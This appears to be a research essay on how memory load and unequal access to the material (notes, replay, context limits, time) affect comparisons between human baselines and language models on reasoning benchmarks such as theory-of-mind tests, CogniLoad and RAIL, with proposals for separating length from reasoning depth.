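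The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words each. Each story had ten statements about the characters' thoughts and feelings, from the second order to the sixth, and ten factual statements of matching length, each containing two to six facts. Half the statements were true. Each of 29,259 people in the United Kingdom read one story twice and judged a single statement, so nobody could improve with practice. Some had the story on the screen when they answered, and the rest relied on memory. GPT-4 always had the story in its context window.

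Seeing the 200-word story while answering made no significant difference to people's accuracy, so most people can evidently remember a story of that length for a minute or two. According to the appendix of the 2024 preprint, people judged 92.1% of the belief statements correctly with the story in view and 88.6% without it. For factual statements, the figures were 99.3% and 95.7%.

However, these percentages measure how often the majority was right, not how often the average person was. About 52 people judged each statement in each version of the test, and the researchers counted only the majority's answer. The test could therefore have missed a real benefit to individuals. Suppose that seeing the story raised the share of people who answered correctly from 70% to 85%. The majority would be right almost every time in both cases, so the score would barely change.

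Majority voting also makes for a strong human baseline. If 52 people each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 91% of the time. GPT-4 was really competing with a crowd, and overall it did about as well (89% against 90%). The scores by order combine the answers given with and without the story:

| Order | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% |
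| 4 | 82% | 73% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% |

The abstract reports that GPT-4 "exceeds adult performance on 6th order inferences", but the researchers' own paired test found no significant difference at that order. The only significant difference between people and GPT-4 was at the fifth order, where people did better. The sixth-order scores are also less reliable than they look, because the 56 judgements behind them come from only 14 statements, each used in four versions of the test. The majority answer among people was wrong on ten of these judgements, and GPT-4's answer was wrong on four. Three awkward statements could account for all ten of the human errors, and one could account for all four of GPT-4's. Awkward statements are a real possibility, because people did badly on 17 statements in a pilot study, and the researchers found that 15 of those had ambiguous wording, which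 they then corrected.

If people really are worse at the sixth order, forgetting the story is unlikely to be the main reason, but the statement itself may still overload them. To judge the one about Anna, a reader has to work out what Ella wants, whether Dev fears it, whether Carla knows about the fear, and so on. The statement stays on the screen, but the reader has to remember each result while working out the next, much like the running total in 347 × 286. A factual statement of the same length puts less load on memory because the reader can check its six facts one at a time.

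Street and colleagues also suggest that the grammar of sixth-order statements may burden people but not GPT-4, though their results support this only weakly. If the burden grew with each extra mental state, people's scores should have fallen steadily, but people did as badly at the fourth order as at the sixth, and almost perfectly at the fifth.

### A harder question, with a pen

People can do far worse than this with the story in front of them. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* that earlier tests of nested beliefs were too easy to pass, because someone who follows only part of the chain often gets a true-or-false question right. They took a nine-level statement from an earlier study and shortened it in 16 ways, starting from either end. Fourteen of the shortened versions had the same answer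 as the full one.

They wrote new stories in which the characters hold different beliefs, so that stopping partway usually leads to a wrong answer. In one, a girl hides her brother's drawing behind a bush, the wind blows it under the car, and the family then makes and changes several plans for it. The reader has to choose from seven places to say where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks the drawing is. Street and colleagues would count this as a sixth-order question.

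The story stayed on the screen throughout, yet people answered only 17% of the new seven-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 14%. The same people correctly answered 80% of the questions about stories from the older research, which also had seven options. A $4 bonus for a perfect score made no significant difference.

In a second study, a new group scored 15% under ordinary conditions. Another group scored 45% after the researchers offered a £10 bonus, urged people to take their time, let them use pen and paper, and led up to the full question through four simpler ones. A model that scored 30% would have beaten the group without help and lost to the group with it. Because the researchers introduced all these changes together, we can't tell how much the pen and paper contributed. The help also worked much better on one story (19 of 30 people correct) than on the other (8 of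 30).

Street and colleagues also used true-or-false statements, so partial reasoning may have raised the scores of both people and GPT-4. If so, many readers did less reasoning than a sixth-order statement appears to require.

Some researchers deliberately exclude note-taking from the comparison. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, compared students with GPT-3 on stories with up to seven levels of nesting, and excluded nine of the 128 students because they had taken notes. GPT-3 kept up with the remaining students up to four levels and then fell behind. The exclusion made sense because the researchers wanted to find out how much of an ordinary human ability exposure to language could explain. For a comparison of reasoning, the nine note-takers would be more useful, since their conditions were closest to those of a model that can reread the whole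 story.

### Spoken puzzles heard only once

Listeners usually have less access to the material than readers, because they can't go back over what they have heard. *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 audio models on hearing, reasoning, memory, knowledge and efficiency. For the human baseline, 24 adults each answered 100 of the 640 questions and could play each clip only once. They averaged 63%, lower than six of the models.

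The reasoning score combined three kinds of question. The table compares people with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, on 20 questions of each kind.

| Task | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what rule or property a set of sounds shares | 77% | 100% |
| Reasoning about quantities | 50% | 79% |
| Applying a series of rules in order | 40% | 88% |

In the rule-following task, sounds stand for instructions. A sniff may mean "reverse", a cough "duplicate" and a cleared throat "delete", and the listener has to apply each instruction to the result of the one before. Jin and colleagues think people probably did worse on the last two tasks because they could not easily write down their steps, which increased the load on working memory. They advise readers to treat the human score as a reference for these conditions "rather than as a ceiling of human fluid reasoning".

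That warning is in an appendix, while the main text ranks people behind 17 of the models in reasoning. Jin and colleagues meant each task to measure one ability without depending on another, but they acknowledge in the warning that the reasoning score depends partly on memory.

Their explanation is plausible, because people trailed Gemini by 48 points on the task with the most to keep track of and by 23 on finding what sounds have in common. People also scored 26.5 to Gemini's 99.4 on a pure memory task, in which a short burst of unrelated words interrupted a conversation and they had to recall only those words afterwards. But neither result shows what people would have scored with a pencil and a replay button, which could have been tested on a second group of listeners at fairly low cost.

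### When the model has less access

Access also includes knowing what the task is, and models have sometimes been at a disadvantage here. Millière and Rathkopf discuss research on nested grammar in which models initially did worse than people at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The models caught up once Lampinen gave them a few examples.

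The sentences were short, so a larger context window would have made no difference. The examples probably helped by showing the models what to do, as training had done for people. Only the models were tested on the most deeply nested sentences, so there was no human score to compare with theirs.

A test may also prevent the model from writing out its reasoning. Street and colleagues took GPT-4's answers from the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false", so it could not write out any steps, while people could at least reread the statement and think it over. An evaluator who gives people paper should normally let the model write a chain of thought as well.

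*RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, gave people and two models identical packets of text for 60 questions. The human readers' majority answer was right on 38 questions, while GPT-5.1 got 28 right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 25. People spent about nine minutes on each question. Their lead might shrink if each person's answers were scored separately, and 60 questions is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that people can outperform a model at reasoning about a text when both have the same pages.

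### What a human baseline should report

Readers can judge whether access was equal only if the evaluator describes it. Cowley, Natter and colleagues complained in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that machine learning had no agreed method for testing people, and many reports still leave out basic facts. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering. Fifty-two had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken the test, and only one stated a time limit.

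Some guidelines now cover part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, says developers should state how many people took the test, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked. Developers should also describe any differences between the human and AI versions and, if they have no human baseline, explain why. Burnell and colleagues want people to get the same examples and response format as the system. Format can greatly affect scores. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on 192 questions, people's scores fell by 16 to 21 points.

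A baseline for a test with a heavy memory load needs some further details:

- whether the material stayed in view, and whether people could search or replay it
- whether they could take notes, and how many did
- the time limit and the time people actually took, which differed considerably in *LongBench v2*
- how much practice they had, and whether they earned more for correct answers
- whether the score is an individual average or a majority vote

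Better still, the evaluator can test one group with this help and a similar group without it, and publish both scores. Readers can then see how much the gap depends on access, which they can't learn from an open-book score alone.

### What equal access leaves unequal

A person given the same text as a model still can't use it the way the model does. A model can compare the current token with every earlier one in a single operation. A person has to remember that a passage exists, find it and read it again. If that takes 15 seconds, a question that requires four look-ups takes an extra minute, and one that requires 400 takes an extra hour and forty minutes. Removing the time limit helps, but people get tired, and few evaluators can afford to pay them for a whole day per question.

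Text is also harder for a novice to work with than for an expert, even when all of it is in view. Someone with no legal training who reads a contract has to keep looking up terms that a lawyer already knows, and may forget the start of a clause before reaching the end. Showing them more of the text at once won't solve this, so the evaluator has to recruit people who know the field or give participants time to learn it.

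Help can also do some of the reasoning for people. Before their hardest question, Wilson and colleagues asked where Gran thought the drawing was, then where Dad thought Gran thought it was, and so on. These questions reduced how much people had to remember, but also gave them a good order in which to work. Choosing that order is part of solving the problem, just as setting goals is part of solving Raven's matrices. An evaluator can relieve people's memory by providing paper, time and practice with the format, but should either leave out the intermediate questions or give them to the model too.

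## Varying length and reasoning difficulty separately

Paper, search and extra time help people cope with an item's memory load. An evaluator who generates new items can change the load itself without changing the reasoning, or make the reasoning harder without adding to the load. The comparison of relative scores proposed earlier depends on such items.

### A puzzle with three settings

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, built a generator of logic puzzles to find out why models fail at long reasoning problems. Each puzzle describes several people, changes their attributes one update at a time, and asks about one person's final state. A very small one might read:

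Ana wears green socks and red gloves. Ben wears blue socks and red gloves. Cleo wears blue socks and white gloves.

1. Everyone wearing green socks puts on white gloves.
2. Everyone wearing blue socks and white gloves puts on red socks.
3. Everyone wearing green socks and white gloves puts on blue socks.
4. Everyone wearing red gloves puts on green socks.

What colour are Ana's socks?

They are blue. Update 1 gives Ana white gloves, update 3 gives her blue socks, and the other two affect only Cleo and Ben. The order matters because Ana would end up in red socks if updates 2 and 3 swapped places.

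The generator can vary the puzzle's length from 20 to 250 updates and its difficulty from 1 to 10. At level 10 there are ten people with ten attributes each, and a single update can have ten conditions and make ten changes. The generator can also vary the share of updates that affect the person in the question from 5% to 95% (it is 50% in the puzzle above). Irrelevant updates still take some work, because a solver can't tell that update 2 doesn't affect Ana without knowing what she is wearing at that point.

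### What made the puzzles hard for models

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models on 140 combinations of these settings. Increasing length reduced accuracy the most. GPT-5 solved 100% of the puzzles with 20 updates, 98% of those with 50 and 76% of those with 250. OpenAI's o3 fell from 99% to 68% over the same range. No other model stayed above 50% at 250 updates, and most scored between 20% and 30%. The most common mistake was giving a wrong final value after losing track of the changes.

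Increasing difficulty lowered scores less for the best models than for weaker ones. GPT-5 fell from 100% at level 1 to 82% at level 10, and o3 fell from 96% to 80%, while 12 of the 22 models were below 50% by level 5.

Many models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the updates were relevant. GPT-5's score, for instance, fell from 97% to 89% as the share of relevant updates rose, then recovered to 91%. A higher share probably makes the task both easier and harder, since it leaves fewer irrelevant updates to rule out but more changes to follow.

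Part of the effect of length came from the test conditions. The researchers allowed a combined 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and the model's reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out on 268 of the 350 longest puzzles. It could not have scored more than 23% on those 350, however well it reasoned. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, splits accuracy into the chance of finishing and the chance of being right after finishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished, whereas many weaker models finished and were wrong, a difference that a plain accuracy score doesn't show.

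### Length also adds reasoning

An evaluator can change each setting independently of the other two, but changing one can affect both memory load and reasoning depth. Going from 50 updates to 250 adds text and, if the share of relevant updates stays the same, also adds changes that depend on earlier ones.

Combining the settings can get around this. A puzzle with 50 updates, half of them relevant, changes the person in question 25 times, and so does one with 250 updates, a tenth of them relevant. The table shows the accuracy predicted at difficulty 5 by the formulas that Kaiser and colleagues fitted to each model's results.

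| Updates | Relevant updates | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 99% | 54% |
| 250 | 25 | 92% | 25% |
| 250 | 125 | 74% | 15% |

Adding 200 irrelevant updates lowers both scores, so length alone hurts performance. But GPT-5 loses only 7 points from the added length, and another 18 when the number of relevant updates rises to 125. An evaluator who compared only the top and bottom rows would attribute the whole drop to length, when part of it comes from the need for deeper reasoning.

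The difficulty setting has the opposite problem. Someone following Ana through a puzzle has to remember one attribute at level 1 and ten at level 10, where the updates are also several times longer. A person without paper could fail at level 10 because they forgot the colour of her gloves, even if they found every inference easy.

### Changing only the presentation

Educational psychologists distinguish the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty added by its presentation. In cognitive load theory, which John Sweller introduced in 1988, the first is intrinsic load and the second is extraneous load. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) changed only the presentation of 200 mathematical word problems, 200 chains of linked statements, and 200 analogies that follow a hidden rule. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for five small open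 models before and after some of the changes.

| Change | Mathematics | Linked statements | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the steps within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| Shuffle the steps of several problems together | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Leave one detail to be inferred | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |
| Keep a three-word sequence in mind as well | 88.3 → 88.5 | 97.2 → 95.9 | 45.0 → 38.5 |

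Shuffling lowered scores by up to 34 points without adding any text. Token count is therefore a poor measure of how hard the tokens are for a model to use. Having to remember three extra words did not affect the models' performance in mathematics, though it would interfere with a person's mental arithmetic.

Gupta and colleagues count leaving a detail to be inferred as a change in presentation, because the answer stays the same. That classification is doubtful, since the model has to draw an extra conclusion, which makes the reasoning deeper. The large drop on linked statements may therefore be partly a drop in reasoning.

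Stronger models were also sensitive to presentation in more realistic tests. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models about legal contracts and scientific papers, then added unrelated passages or papers around the relevant one. The average score for overlap with the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 74.4 to 47.5 for contracts and from 45.7 to 23.7 for papers.

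The researchers also trained a small network to estimate extraneous load from a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. When they made the problems themselves harder, accuracy fell by 17 points in mathematics and 57 in analogies, but the load estimate barely changed. Bad presentation and hard reasoning thus seem to affect a model's internal activity differently. The network was poor at estimating some kinds of load that were missing from its training, but a few examples corrected most of this problem.

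### A queue of a thousand people

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests a single rule on increasingly long problems. The model reads shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", which together put everyone in one line, then says whether one of the two people at the ends is in front of the other. The lines ranged from 4 to 1,024 people, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98% on the shortest to 73% on the longest. Guessing would give 50%.

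A solver can find the first person in a long line without a long chain of inferences. Everyone in the middle appears in two statements, once in front of somebody and once behind somebody, while the people at the ends appear in only one. If Amy appears in only one statement and it puts her in front, she is first in line, and the solver can ignore everyone else. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut themselves and do not treat the length of the line as a measure of reasoning depth.

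This is a good test of length alone for anyone who uses the shortcut, because 1,024 people require no more inferences than 4. A person could find Amy's statement in seconds with a search function, but might otherwise have to read about 6,000 words, which takes 25 minutes. Nobody knows which method the models used, so their mistakes could come from missing the statement or from making an error while following the chain.

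Jiang and Zhai also gave GPT-5.4 the same prompts at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. Each problem had an original version and an equivalent version in which some statements had the form "Bob is behind Amy".

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Equivalent, 4 to 1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Equivalent, 2,048 people |
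|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

Even a little reasoning nearly eliminated errors with up to 1,024 people. The text stayed the same, so the model without reasoning had all the information it needed but failed to use it. Memory alone can't explain the gain, because a chain of thought also adds computation.

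At 2,048 people, the model still got about a third of the equivalent versions wrong at high effort, although it never ran out of room to answer. Length may not be the only reason, because Jiang and Zhai generated the 2,048-person problems with a different mix of wordings.

### Comparing the slopes of people and models

None of these experiments had human test-takers. Gupta and colleagues leave a matched human study to future work, and Jiang and Zhai state that they used no human participants. The results show what makes problems harder for models, but not whether long problems favour models over people. A person with a pencil might lose less accuracy than GPT-5 when a puzzle grows from 50 updates to 250, in which case the longer puzzles would be biased against the model.

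To find out, an evaluator could give the same generated items to people and models and fit this equation separately to each group:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *bL* + *cD* + *eLD*

*L* is the item's memory load and *D* is its reasoning depth, both counted from the lightest and shallowest item in the test. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logistic function introduced earlier turns them back into a probability. The starting level *a* describes performance on the easiest items. The slopes *b* and *c*, normally negative, describe how the log-odds change as load and depth increase. The interaction *e* shows whether added load reduces the log-odds more on deeper items.

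Suppose the equation comes out as 2 − *L* − 0.5*D* for people and 1 − 0.2*L* − 0.5*D* for a model. On the easiest items, people score 88% and the model 73%. At the same depth but with a load of 3, people score 27% and the model 60%. Depth costs both groups the same, so the model's lead on the heavier items is entirely due to load. Other results would mean other things:

| Result | Likely explanation |
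|---|---|
| Load costs people more than the model | Memory or reading time increasingly favours the model |
| Load costs the model more than people | Long items understate the model's reasoning |
| Depth costs one group more, and load costs both the same | The groups differ in how well they handle chains of inference |
| Both slopes are the same, but the starting levels differ | The cause is something neither setting changes, such as practice or understanding the instructions |
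| Load costs people a lot without paper and little with it | People were losing track of information they could have written down |

Slopes alone can mislead. In Kaiser and colleagues' regression, a tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds by 5.1 for GPT-5 and by only 2.75 for Qwen3-32B, although GPT-5 was the much better model. They therefore prefer to compare the length at which each model's accuracy would fall to 50%, which is 383 updates for GPT-5 and 54 for Qwen3-32B with the other settings at their averages. The figure for GPT-5 is an extrapolation, since the longest puzzles had 250 updates.

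The interaction between length and difficulty is even harder to interpret. In 17 of the 22 models, Kaiser and colleagues found that the two together lowered performance more than their separate effects would predict. GPT-5 and o3 showed no such interaction, which the researchers consider consistent with the models handling length and difficulty almost separately.

A simpler explanation is that every step carries a small risk of error. Making a puzzle ten times longer multiplies the number of steps by ten, and making each update five times more complicated multiplies the number of steps by five. The table shows results for two invented models that differ only in their error rate per step.

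| Steps | One slip in 10,000 steps | One slip in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (short, easy) | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 (long, easy) | 90% | 37% |
| 500 (short, hard) | 95% | 61% |
| 5,000 (long, hard) | 61% | 1% |

For the more reliable model, the extra length lowers the log-odds of success by 2.3 on easy puzzles and 2.5 on hard ones, so there is almost no interaction. For the other, it lowers them by 2.8 and 5.4, which is a large interaction, even though both models fail in exactly the same way. GPT-5 and o3 may have shown no interaction only because they made few mistakes. Kaiser and colleagues also gave them only a tenth as many puzzles as most of the other models, which makes an interaction harder to detect.

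The two-factor model described earlier, which multiplies the probability of sufficient memory by the probability of sufficient reasoning, predicts a positive *e* instead. When a heavy load already causes most failures, harder reasoning can add fewer new ones. A negative *e* in people would therefore be evidence against two independent obstacles. It could arise because deeper problems produce more intermediate results to remember, or because each step carries a constant risk of error. Testing people with and without paper would help distinguish these explanations.

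A human version would need smaller puzzles. *Beyond Accuracy* measures the work in a puzzle by counting each condition to check and each change to the person the puzzle asks about as a step. The puzzle about Ana has 8 steps. A puzzle with 250 updates, half of them relevant, at difficulty 10 has about 2,000, which would take a person nearly three hours at five seconds each. Puzzles with 5 to 40 updates should be enough to measure the human slopes. The analysis should allow for differences between individuals, since each person would solve several puzzles and some people would be better at all of them.

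### Rating the items of existing tests

Most published comparisons use tests that weren't generated with adjustable settings, but researchers can instead rate what each existing item demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and locating specific details. Most of the scales run from 0 to 5 or above. The collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Five people rated a sample of the items and agreed on scores, which correlated 0.86 on average with GPT-4o's.

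To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured. They then find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The ratings also predicted whether a model would get an individual item right. On items from unfamiliar benchmarks, they did so better than the other methods tested.

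ADeLe has no scale for working memory, because Zhou and colleagues consider the concept "not very insightful for AI systems". This makes sense for comparing models with one another, but a comparison with people then leaves out the demand that may be distorting the result.

The nearest substitute is Volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to read and complete the task. Zhou and colleagues included it because test designers often make an item harder by adding more easy parts. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill at arithmetic. But Volume combines reading time with working time, so a long report with an easy question could get the same rating as a short proof that takes an afternoon, though only the report involves much text.

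Items rated high on Volume also tend to be rated high on other scales, the same problem that Prunty and colleagues had. The evaluator then can't use regression to tell whether length or depth made people fail, and would have to find or write long, easy items and short, hard ones.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of ADeLe from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found further weaknesses. No item has a rating above 5, which makes the scores of the strongest models less certain. The method also treats each scale almost in isolation. An item at level 5 for reasoning and 2 for everything else counts the same towards the reasoning score as an item at level 5 on every scale. A model that reasons well but does poorly on long tasks would therefore score too low on reasoning.

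The Policy Lab's analysis includes human results for 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test taken by 13- and 14-year-olds. The data gave only the percentage of students who got each question right, so the Policy Lab constructed an imaginary student who correctly answers every question above a certain success rate and fails all the others. Real students are less consistent, and an imaginary one can't show how much memory load reduces a person's performance. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who supplied the data, want to calibrate items against the whole world population in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. The Policy Lab judged that extrapolation "too fragile for now".

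### Disabling parts of a model

Another way to find out which abilities a test requires is to damage a model and see which scores drop. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 questions for each of ten abilities with the help of another model. For each ability, they set to zero the roughly 1% of weights in certain layers that mattered most to those questions. They then divided the resulting drop in benchmark score by the intact model's margin above chance. A result near 1 means the benchmark depends heavily on that ability, and a result near 0 means it hardly does.

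Contextual recall, the ability to repeat details from a short passage without drawing conclusions, is the closest of the ten abilities to memory. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Disabling the weights for contextual recall lowered this to 73.5%, and disabling those for quantitative reasoning lowered it to 74.2%. By this measure, GSM8K depended at least as much on contextual recall as on quantitative reasoning, though both effects were small. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on temporal reasoning and common sense than on deduction.

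The method probably underestimates memory. Kim and colleagues disabled weights only in the parts of the network that process each token separately, not in the attention mechanism that looks up earlier text. When they disabled attention weights too, the GSM8K score fell to 10% in the contextual recall test and 9% in the quantitative one, but the model had become incoherent, so those scores are weak evidence about either ability.

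The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method requires access to a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models. The method also measures what a benchmark requires of a particular model. A person may need to remember things that the model looks up, so a benchmark could show almost no dependence on memory in this analysis and still overload the memory of anyone who took it without paper.

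## Limiting the model's context, on purpose or by accident

An evaluator can also restrict how much context the model can use. The result is easiest to interpret when the score stays the same. If a model that can use only a few thousand tokens still outscores people, a million-token window can't be the reason for its lead. A drop is harder to interpret, because the restriction may have removed information the model needed or just put the model in an unfamiliar situation. Some restrictions are accidental, such as an output limit too low for a long solution.

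### Four ways to restrict a model

| Restriction | What the model keeps | What the score can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the context | The most recent text, word for word | Whether the model needed the earlier text | No number of tokens matches human memory |
| Delete text after the model has used it | Whatever the evaluator passes on | Whether old text helps or gets in the way | The task must no longer depend on the deleted text |
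| Allow only notes of a fixed size | Whatever the model chose to write down | How well the model selects what to remember | Poor notes can look like poor reasoning |
| Use an architecture with a fixed-size state | A compressed record of everything so far | How a model copes with a memory limit it trained under | It is a different model |

Shortening the context can't reproduce human working memory. The four chunks a person can hold in working memory may be four words or four familiar chess formations, and people remember a novel's plot after putting it down. A model that could use only the last 20 tokens of the novel would know almost nothing about it and would have no room for the question. Short contexts do make models more like human readers in one respect. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) cites earlier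 work in which limiting a model's access to context improved its predictions of how long people take to read, although reading times don't measure reasoning.

Deleting a text before asking about it has the same problem, since a person would remember the gist and the model would retain nothing. The method works better on puzzles in which the current position contains everything the solver needs. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which red checkers on the left of a row must swap places with the same number of blue checkers on the right by sliding into the one empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour. It gives each model the best strategy and compares three conditions. The model either writes out the whole solution at once, restarts from the current position whenever it chooses to stop, or makes each move in a separate call that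 shows only the instructions and the current position.

Making each move separately generally worked best. The model's earlier working had evidently interfered with later moves, so a longer context hurt performance in these puzzles.

GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger checkers puzzles, where it did better with restarts. In a puzzle with 15 checkers a side, it got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The position already contained all the necessary information, so the earlier moves must have helped in some other way. When GPT-5.2 got a hard move wrong, it typically added an extra checker to a long row of identical ones, a copying mistake that has little to do with strategy.

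Deleting the history also makes mistakes permanent, because nothing in the next call shows the model that anything has gone wrong. With 11 checkers a side, o4-mini completed 14% of the puzzles one move at a time, or 76% when software requested each move repeatedly and took a vote. With 12 a side, those figures fell to 0% and 16%. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes more than half the time. Pushkin and Abbé's own method, which has the model look eight moves ahead when the votes are split, raised o4-mini's success rate to 76% with 13 a side. It used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 460,000 for single moves without voting.

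In these puzzles, the position is already a summary. A model reading a long document has to select what to keep, as the agents in *CorpusQA* did with their fixed-size notes. A wrong answer may then come from bad reasoning or from bad notes, especially if the model received the question only after reading. To find out which, an evaluator could give the same notes to a person who is good at such questions. If that person can't answer either, the notes probably lack something important.

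### Models with a fixed-size state

A transformer's memory grows with every token it reads. Some other architectures, such as the older LSTM and the newer Mamba, instead update a state of constant size, which puts a hard limit on how much they can remember word for word.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the limit with a counting argument. Suppose the state consists of three bits, so it has eight possible values, and the model has to repeat a string of four bits, of which there are 16. Some strings must leave the model in the same state, and it will then give the same answer for all of them. It can be right for at most eight of the 16 strings. In general, if the state has *m* bits and the string has *L* symbols from an alphabet of *D*,

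share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2ᵐ / *D*ᴸ

Real states are much larger. One with 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could in principle store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But fixed-state models were also slow to learn to use their space. In one experiment, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters with about a hundredth as many training examples as fixed-state models needed. When the researchers trained both kinds of model on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, the fixed-state models' accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' declined gradually.

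In a test of existing models, Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at looking up numbers in a phone book included in the prompt, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text. An evaluator who used only the phone book test would therefore badly underrate Mamba's general skill with language.

Fixed-state models can make up for a small memory by storing information outside the model. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes training them to use an external memory tool, which helped them solve longer problems than those they were trained on. After training on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight discs, Mamba got at least 99.75% of tokens right on puzzles with twelve. Whether it solved a whole puzzle still varied between training runs, because a single wrong token can ruin a long solution.

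### Adding a second task

People doing two things at once tend to rely more on what is plausible, so they may take "The letter wrote the poet" to mean that the poet wrote the letter. Emura and Sugawara tested whether a second task has the same effect on language models. They put the parts of a sum between the words of a sentence, as in "The 4 letter + wrote 3 the = poet", and then asked a yes-or-no question about the sentence.

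Each model saw sentences without sums, sentences with sums to ignore, and sentences with sums to solve. The last two conditions contained the same jumbled text, so any difference in results must come from the instructions. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to rely more on plausibility when they had to solve the sums, although the two reasoning models still scored close to 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the jumbled text probably caused most of their errors.

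A small group of people showed a similar pattern:

| Human accuracy | No sums | Sums to ignore | Sums to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible sentences | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible sentences | 92% | 84% | 75% |

The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 points when participants had no sums to solve and 6.4 points when they did. Only 14 of the 33 participants remained after screening, too few for a statistical test.

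The method's main advantage is that it puts the same model under different amounts of pressure, whereas the earlier reading-time studies produced different models by limiting context access. But the pressure differs from what a person faces, because the whole sentence stays in the model's context window while it does the sums. The second task may make the sentence harder to process without making it harder to store, which would fit Gupta and colleagues' finding that remembering three extra words had no effect on models' mathematics. The experiment shows that some models make more human-like mistakes when they have more to do, but it doesn't limit their memory to human size.

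### AlphaStar's handicaps

A well-known attempt to take away a machine's physical advantages comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. Human players see only part of the map at a time, through a camera, and their clicking speed is limited. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent.

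Critics replied that the average was misleading. AlphaStar's rate rose above 1,000 actions a minute during some battles, and it clicked with a precision no person could match. It could also see every visible unit on the map without moving a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game in January 2019. This was one game, and the version had trained for only a week, so it is weak evidence that having to use the camera caused the loss.

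A later version of AlphaStar was restricted to a camera view and 22 actions in any five seconds. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Wünsch, who had advised DeepMind, considered the conditions fair. But 22 actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, close to the earlier average, and AlphaStar could bunch them together at the decisive moment. Much of a professional's clicking is also redundant, so AlphaStar could have more control with the same number of actions.

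A language model limited to 50 words of notes would still have a similar advantage over a person without paper. The model could use all 50 words exactly as written, while the person would forget or garble some of them.

### What if the model never trained under the restriction?

A language model may do badly with a restricted context because it has never had to work that way. Similarly, a right-handed person who had to write a timed mathematics exam with the left hand would probably score lower, but not because they were worse at mathematics. GPT-5.2's results on the hardest checkers moves support this objection, because its accuracy fell by half even though the restriction removed no information it needed.

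The most direct answer is to train the model under the restriction, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. But outsiders can't retrain most leading models, and retraining produces a different model, whose score may be weak evidence of the original's capabilities.

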